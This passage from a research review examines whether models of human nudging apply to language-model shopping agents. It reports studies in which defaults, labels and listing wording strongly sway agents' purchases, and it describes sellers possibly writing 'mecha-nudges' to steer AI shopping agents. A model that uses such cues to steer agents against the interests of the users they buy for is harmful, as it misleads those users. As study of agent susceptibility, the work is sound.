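Past behaviour is an inexpensive substitute for such measurements. *Does One Size Fit All for Behavioral Interventions?*, a newsletter from the Behavior Change for Good Initiative, describes flu vaccination trials led by Ilana Brody that included nearly 3 million customers of an American pharmacy chain. Messages that made it easier to act on an existing intention raised vaccination among people who had been vaccinated the year before, but not significantly among those who had not. Information about flu and the vaccine mainly strengthened the intention to get vaccinated among people who had skipped the previous year's shot.

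Part of this difference could come from the groups' different baseline rates. Suppose 60% of the first group and 5% of the second would get vaccinated anyway. A push of 0.2 points would then raise vaccination by about 5 percentage points in the first group and 1 in the second. But a trial this large should detect a rise of one percentage point, so the push was probably weaker for people who had not been vaccinated. The attention account explains this well, because it says a reminder helps only if the person's own weights already favour the vaccine. Szollosi, Wang-Ly and Newell's account predicts the same pattern, treating a nudge as a reminder for people who agree with the nudger and as persuasion for people who do not.

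*Scaling Nudges* (2025) notes that studies of reminders and of appeals to people's identity contradict each other, and it examines baseline motivation and substitution as systematic sources of variation. Substitution can happen when a nudge changes where people do something without changing whether they do it. If a pharmacy's message attracts customers who would otherwise have been vaccinated by their doctor, the pharmacy's records overstate the message's effect on vaccination.

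### Stakes, complexity and time

Sparsity and rational inattention both imply that nudges should matter less when more is at stake, and Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues' reminder experiment supported this. The syntheses are loosely consistent with it. In Maier and colleagues' uncorrected averages, the effect was largest for food choices (0.66) and smallest for financial ones (0.23). But food and financial choices differ in many ways besides the stakes, and the retirement savings default has one of the largest effects on record even though it involves a great deal of money.

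The metalevel model implies that a default should help more in complicated choices, where comparing the options takes more effort. Mertens and colleagues did not test this. They compared effects by location, age group, type of experiment and publication year, and found a difference only by year, with smaller effects in newer studies.

There is stronger evidence that changing the structure of a choice works better than giving people information about it. *Small on average* (Busch, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 110 studies of food choices, in which defaults and the availability of dishes consistently outperformed labels and information campaigns. The five accounts help to explain why, since a health label can only influence people who care about health, whereas a default can work in several other ways. Hu and colleagues' average was also higher for structure (0.40) than for information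 (0.23), although the difference was not statistically reliable.

A default can also fail for reasons outside these models. In one study that Szaszi and colleagues describe, some people received a letter with a colonoscopy appointment already booked, and others had to book their own. Attendance was 22% lower among those whose appointment was booked for them. The booked appointment was not a full default, since anyone who did nothing still missed the examination. It may also have been a worse option, because a date that someone else picks is less likely to be convenient.

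Time to deliberate matters most for the starting-point account, because a nudge that only gives an option a head start should have little effect on someone who thinks about a letter for a week. The small effects of the nudge units' letters are consistent with this, but several other explanations could also account for them. The finding in *Nudgeability* about careful thinking is evidence that not all nudges are head starts.

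The information account predicts that a nudge's effect will depend on who set it up. In the experiments in *Nudgeability*, students imagined choosing elective courses, some of which were preselected. The preselection had more effect when the students learned that the university administration had made it.

### Testing many nudges at once

Comparing nudges from different trials confuses the effect of the nudge with the effect of the setting. A megastudy avoids this by testing many interventions at once, on one population, with one measure of success. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes one in which 28 teams of scientists wrote 22 text messages encouraging people to get a flu shot. The study randomly assigned almost 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients to receive one of the messages or none.

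All 22 messages raised vaccination. Sending several messages worked better than sending one, as we would expect if reminders work by bringing the shot back to people's attention. The most effective message told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you". In follow-up experiments, part of its advantage came from a sense of exclusivity, which suggests that the wording changed what people believed about the offer.

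The winner of such a contest usually looks better than it is. If all 22 messages were equally good, the highest result would still be about 1.9 standard errors above the average by chance. Duckworth and Milkman therefore recommend adjusting the winner's estimated effect downwards.

Megastudies have so far provided more evidence about which message works than about why it works. Duckworth and Milkman acknowledge that these trials have not yet greatly improved our understanding of what works best for whom, and that researchers have not chosen interventions that systematically cover the theoretical possibilities. A megastudy designed around the five accounts could first record how much each patient wants the shot, then test one message that only reminds patients, one that only informs them and one that only makes booking easier.

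### After the nudge is gone

The accounts differ more clearly about what happens after a nudge ends. Suppose a nudge raises the salad's share from 45% to 62%, and the canteen then removes the nudge. The table shows what each account predicts the diner would choose a week later, including between the pasta and the fish dish, which started out tied and which the canteen never promoted.

| What the nudge changed | Salad over pasta | Fish over pasta |
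|---|---|---|
| Decision weights | 62% | 62% |
| Belief about the salad | 62% | 50% |
| Attention or effort, if the diner forgets what they learned | 45% | 50% |
| Starting point | 45% | 50% |

The table assumes that new weights and beliefs do not fade. A diner who remembers what a label showed is like one whose beliefs changed, so an attention nudge can have a lasting effect on choices of familiar dishes but none on choices of new ones.

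The best field evidence comes from home energy reports like those that Allcott and Kessler studied. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, their effect fades by 10 to 20% a year after the reports stop, so a third to three fifths of it would remain after five years. A pure attention effect would fade faster, while a permanent change in weights or beliefs would not fade. The persistence may come from habit, which none of the five accounts describes directly, although repeated choices could build up a starting-point bias. Households may also have bought more efficient appliances.

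Persistence alone does not show whether a nudge changed people's decision weights or formed a habit. *Emotion Beyond Bias* makes a similar point and argues that researchers should also check whether the change transfers to situations in which people have not practised the behaviour. For energy reports, they could check whether households also cut their water use. Valuing the environment more should reduce both energy and water use, but a habit of turning off the lights should reduce only energy use.

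Defaults can instead persist because people never make the choice again. An employee automatically enrolled in a 401(k) stays enrolled for years without any lasting change in preferences. But the starting-point and effort accounts both imply that the effect would disappear if the employee moved to a job without automatic enrolment.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* uses this difference to classify behaviours. Enrolling in a pension takes one decision, whereas taking medicine every day takes effort each time, so the paper predicts that nudges will work better for the first kind. Hu and colleagues' averages roughly fit this prediction, at 0.45 for environmental choices, 0.33 for food and 0.17 for health, but the differences were not significant and many food choices recur daily. The paper suggests testing the idea by recoding existing trials according to how much repeated effort the behaviour takes. Researchers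 could also recode them for stakes and complexity.

Long follow-ups are rare. Duckworth and Milkman note that most megastudies have tried to change behaviour for a month or two at most, which is too short to distinguish a lasting change in belief from the memory of a recent message.

### Forecasting effects in advance

No published study appears to have used any of the five accounts to forecast the size of a nudge's effect in a field trial before the trial began. Li, Lu and Yin predicted the choices people made with a machine's advice, but only after fitting their model to other choices made with the same advice. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths predicted effects in advance, but in games where they set the cost of each look themselves. Benkert, Liu and Netzer's predictions from response times came closest to a useful forecast, but they rank groups and do not give the size of the effect.

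Expert predictions are not a hard benchmark to beat. DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people, including academics, students and staff of nudge units, to predict the average effects in their two sets of trials. The table shows the median prediction for the nudge units' trials, where the average effect was 1.4 percentage points.

| Forecasters | Median prediction |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.0 points |
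| Researchers who had run no field experiments | 5.0 points |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 3.5 points |
| Staff of nudge units | 1.95 points |

The nudge unit staff came close, probably because they knew the typical results of their own work. They predicted only 3.3 points for the journal trials, below both the true average of 8.7 and the 6 points that forecasters as a whole predicted. Each group seems to have assumed that other trials resembled the ones it knew best.

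Forecasters were much worse at predicting which nudges would work better than others. Each person predicted the effects of three nudges from a set of 14. The median predictions correlated only weakly with the results (roughly 0.4, not statistically significant). Experienced forecasters did no better than beginners at this. With only 14 nudges, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

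To beat these forecasts, a model would have to predict how effects differ between nudges, since anyone can now predict 1.4 points for every nudge. Szaszi and colleagues' 2025 review shows why this is hard without a theory. It lists eight factors that could change the effect of a default, including the importance of the topic, the ease of changing the option and whether people see the default as a recommendation. These factors can interact in 247 ways, far more than separate trials could test.

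The models make this problem smaller by reducing the list of factors to a few quantities that combine in a fixed way. Importance affects the decision weights, ease of change affects the effort of switching, and a perceived recommendation affects beliefs. The model implies how these factors interact, so researchers don't have to estimate each interaction separately. This is the strongest practical reason to use a model in the field, but it only helps if researchers can measure the quantities before the trial. They can estimate a population's weights from a survey of choices. It is harder to find out how much a particular letter will change people's attention or beliefs without sending it to some of them first.

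## Whether the models hold for language-model agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system trained to predict text) takes actions such as clicking on a web page. Researchers can test a nudge by giving thousands of identical copies of an agent the same choice, with and without the nudge.

Agents are also a useful test of the human models, because they can take the same tasks as people but face different limits on attention and effort. A diner has to read the menu one dish at a time and may find comparing dishes tiresome, while an agent receives the whole page as text and does not get tired. If people respond to nudges mainly because attention and effort are scarce, agents should respond much less. The information account predicts no such difference, since an agent can also treat a default as advice. But similar behaviour would be weak evidence of a similar cause, because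 language models learn from text that people wrote and may reproduce human habits without the limits that produced them.

### The basket game

In 2025, Cherep and colleagues tested eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the basket game. The agents saw the grid as a text table and lost the same number of points as people did for each cell they uncovered.

People ended up with the default basket 88% of the time. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini did so essentially every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 33% without the nudge to 99% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the human figure, although it always declined the default at the start and then usually chose the same basket anyway.

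The default was usually hard to beat in this game, so accepting every default was not a mistake. Early suggestions are a better test, because the program picked the suggested basket at random. People accepted 37% of them, and the models accepted between 62% and 99%. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o earned 171 points, as much as people did, but no model averaged more than 159 with an early suggestion.

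Two of the language models took only 13% and 15% of late suggestions. The metalevel model predicts such a drop, but people barely showed one in this analysis, so the two language models fit this prediction better than people did.

The language models' searches fit the metalevel model worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without uncovering any cells. GPT-4o Mini often uncovered cells in multiples of five, probably whole rows or columns, and without a default it earned 143 points, less than the 150 from choosing at random. In the metalevel model, whether to look again depends on what the last look revealed, so a player should rarely open a whole row regardless of what each cell shows. Asking the language models to reason step by step changed little. Showing them examples of human games brought some models' searches closer to people's, but the models remained oversensitive to the nudges.

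These models are now old, but *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that agents still fail to search optimally when looking has a cost, whether researchers instruct them or train them by trial and error. Reasoning does not seem to be the obstacle, since even a small model could follow the best policy in a puzzle about which boxes to pay to open when it knew the odds for each box. Agents may therefore have the same weakness as the people in Bronchetti and colleagues' experiments, who misjudged what help with a task was worth.

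Cherep and colleagues also tested the optimal nudges, which reveal the cells that a model of human thinking picks out. Like people, four of the eight language models earned least with random cells, more with extreme cells and most with the optimal ones. o3-Mini averaged 180 points with the optimal cells, compared with 174 for people. The optimal cells point towards good baskets, so any player that uses them sensibly should gain, and o3-Mini's score doesn't show that it thinks the way the human model assumes.

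### Defaults and labels in an online shop

Two studies from 2026 moved the test to a simulated grocery shop, adapted from an experiment with people. The agent operated the website by itself and bought one of two products in each of six categories. In one condition, the shop preselected one product in each pair. In another, it labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

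In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) ran 3,600 agents built on six models and recorded 21,600 choices. Half of the agents ran with reasoning switched off and half with it set to high. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran 1,800 agents built on three "decision models" (Jev, d1 and Decision-1). These models give each available action a probability instead of generating text, and the agent takes the most likely action. The table shows how often agents bought the target product.

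| Agent | No nudge | Preselected | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, no reasoning | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Six language models, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Jev | 47% | 99.9% | 82% |
| d1 | 48% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Decision-1 | 49% | 97.5% | 75% |

On the logistic scale, a rise from 50% to 92% is a push of about 2.4 points, more than three times the push in the canteen. The true push may be larger. Each product was the target for half of the agents, so the average without a nudge would be 50% even if the agents always bought the same milk, and such agents would be harder to move than undecided ones. Halimeh and colleagues report that their agents responded more strongly than the people in the original experiment.

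The information account easily explains the label's effect. Customer satisfaction is a fact about the product, and the shop otherwise offered little more than a picture and a short description, so an agent that believed the label had good reason to follow it. More reasoning made the label slightly more effective, which makes sense if the agent was treating the label as evidence.

The default behaves more like a head start. Its effect was largest in the models that do not deliberate, smaller in language models without reasoning, and smallest with high reasoning. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut the share who kept the default from 84% to 48%. The starting-point account predicts this order, but the two studies are only roughly comparable because they used slightly different software and instructions. A simpler possible explanation is that an agent that only has to pick its next click sees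 that the page already contains a product and moves on. Neither study fitted a diffusion model, but researchers could try to do so using the length of an agent's reasoning as a stand-in for response time.

Halimeh and colleagues point out that the agents lack the mental limits psychologists usually use to explain nudges. A default can therefore work without those limits, though they may still be why it works on people. Reasoning weakened the effect of the default mainly in the larger models and strengthened the effect of the label mainly in the smaller ones. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and treat it as tentative.

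### Listings that suit machines

Sellers have a reason to find out what sways AI agents. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Giulio Frey and Kawin Ethayarajh define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a product description. The phrase might sway a shopping agent, but human buyers who are already reading the reviews would hardly notice it.

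Their measure is usable information, which is how much a listing helps a particular kind of predictor to guess a decision:

usable information = H(decision) − H(decision | listing)

H is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gives to the actual decision, calculated first without the listing and then with it. The predictor is the best one within a limited class, such as one language model after training. Suppose an agent selects half of all listings. Without the listing, the predictor's best estimate is 50%, so H is 1 bit. If the listing lets it give the actual decision a probability of 80% every time, H falls to 0.32 bits, so the listing holds 0.68 bits of usable information. Encrypting the listing would preserve its information in the ordinary sense but make it useless to this predictor. Because the measure depends on the reader, researchers can apply it separately to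 machines and people.

Frey and Ethayarajh applied it to more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. About 1.06 million of the listings predated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-5-mini, standing in for a shopping agent, decided whether to select or pass over each listing. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict those decisions with and without the text.

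Listings from before ChatGPT held 0.645 bits of machine-usable information, and later ones held 0.143 bits more, out of a possible gain of 0.355 bits. The probability that the predictor typically gave the right decision rose from about 78% to 86%. The increase began soon after ChatGPT's release, faded, and resumed after late 2024, when ChatGPT became able to search live listings.

Several checks make simple explanations of the increase less likely. Rewriting old listings with a language model raised the machine figure by only 0.019 bits, so AI-polished prose is not enough to explain the change. Drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, showed no increase. For human readers, the newer listings held 0.015 fewer bits of usable information, a difference that was not statistically significant. The human figure comes from people's own estimates of how predictable their choices were, so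 it is not strictly comparable with the machine figure.

Because the study is observational, it can show that listings changed and when, but not why. Sellers may have written for agents, copied successful competitors, or started selling different things. The older listings are only those still online in November 2025, so they may not be typical of what sellers wrote in 2022. The study also did not observe agents shopping. Among listings the simulated agent selected, each additional bit of machine-usable information was associated with 82% more customer reviews, but this fell to 16% after the researchers accounted for the seller and the listing's age.

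The measure also differs from the usual idea of a nudge because it has no direction. A word like "junk", which makes rejection easier to predict, counts as usable information just as much as a word that makes selection easier to predict. Researchers could test whether sellers can steer agents towards their products by rewriting a random half of a set of listings and comparing how often agents buy from each half. To explain how the steering works, they would need to know what the agents weigh when they choose.

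### Whether agents weigh features at all

Researchers have estimated feature weights in language models with the same logistic regressions they use for people. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels that differed in price, stars, review scores and other features. Five of the models chose the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, so their choices gave no usable weights. For the other 23, weights estimated from choices between two hotels predicted the pick among five new ones 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

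The weights set both the trade-off between price and quality and how consistent choices are. More capable models had larger weights, so they chose more consistently, but they did not lean more towards price or towards quality. At $250 a night, the amount a model would pay for one extra point of review score ranged from $68 to $1,071, while published estimates for people run from nothing to about $61. These agents therefore fit the form of the human model but not its weights.

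Other agents seem to follow rules. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models chose between two products in an online shop. Some products carried a nudge, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people made the same choices. The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen, for people and for three of the models.

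| | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |

The last two columns fit a weighted sum, which predicts that the same nudge changes more choices in a tie. A weighted sum also predicts that a wider gap in price or rating should matter more, but widening the gaps added little. The agents behaved more as if they took the better-rated product, then the cheaper one if ratings were equal, and then the nudged one if prices were equal too. Expert recommendations had almost no effect on agents told that the user distrusted experts, while agents told that the user valued experts followed the recommendations almost every time. Kireyev's results look less like fixed rules, since many of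 the models responded steadily to price across a wide range.

Presentation can change the fitted weights. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) estimated what three models would pay for features of a hotel room. Cutting the description of the hotel's club to a bare mention roughly halved what each model would pay for access. Adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled what one model would pay for a harbour view and more than quadrupled it for the other two. This is the closest evidence that wording shifts an agent's weights, but the longer descriptions also contained more facts. A club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that might not, so some of the change may be in the models' beliefs about what the hotel offers rather than in their weights.

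Instructions have a clearer effect, as they did in the food experiments. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers told a shopping model to ignore the position of products on the page. When they also told it to prioritise price, its weight on the logarithm of price strengthened from −2.56 to −6.21, and the bonus for first place fell from 1.95 to 1.15. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) uses a subtler prompt. The study has 140,000 choices and adds a term to measure how much a cue about pleasure, rather than usefulness, changes a model's sensitivity to price and quality.

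A weight on price also lets us measure a nudge in money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) defines a cue's price-equivalent as the price rise that would exactly cancel its effect on an agent's recommendation. If a cue adds b points to an option's score and the weight on the logarithm of price is −w, that rise is e^(b/w) − 1. For the most price-sensitive model in Kireyev's study, with a w of 7.02, a cue that adds 0.7 points would cancel a price rise of 10%. For the least sensitive of the models that clearly responded to price, with a w of 0.40, the same cue would cancel a rise of 475%. The price-equivalent combines the effects of information and presentation, so it doesn't show whether a cue changed the agent's beliefs or only added a fixed bonus to the score.

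No study appears to have estimated how a default changes each of an agent's weights. Researchers could run that experiment on models whose intended weights they know, which they cannot do with people. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to choose according to weights chosen in advance, used logistic regression to check that the training had worked, and compared the fitted weights with those the models reported using. If a label pushed such a model's fitted weight on health well above the intended one, Gabaix's attention factor could not explain the increase, because it cannot exceed 1.
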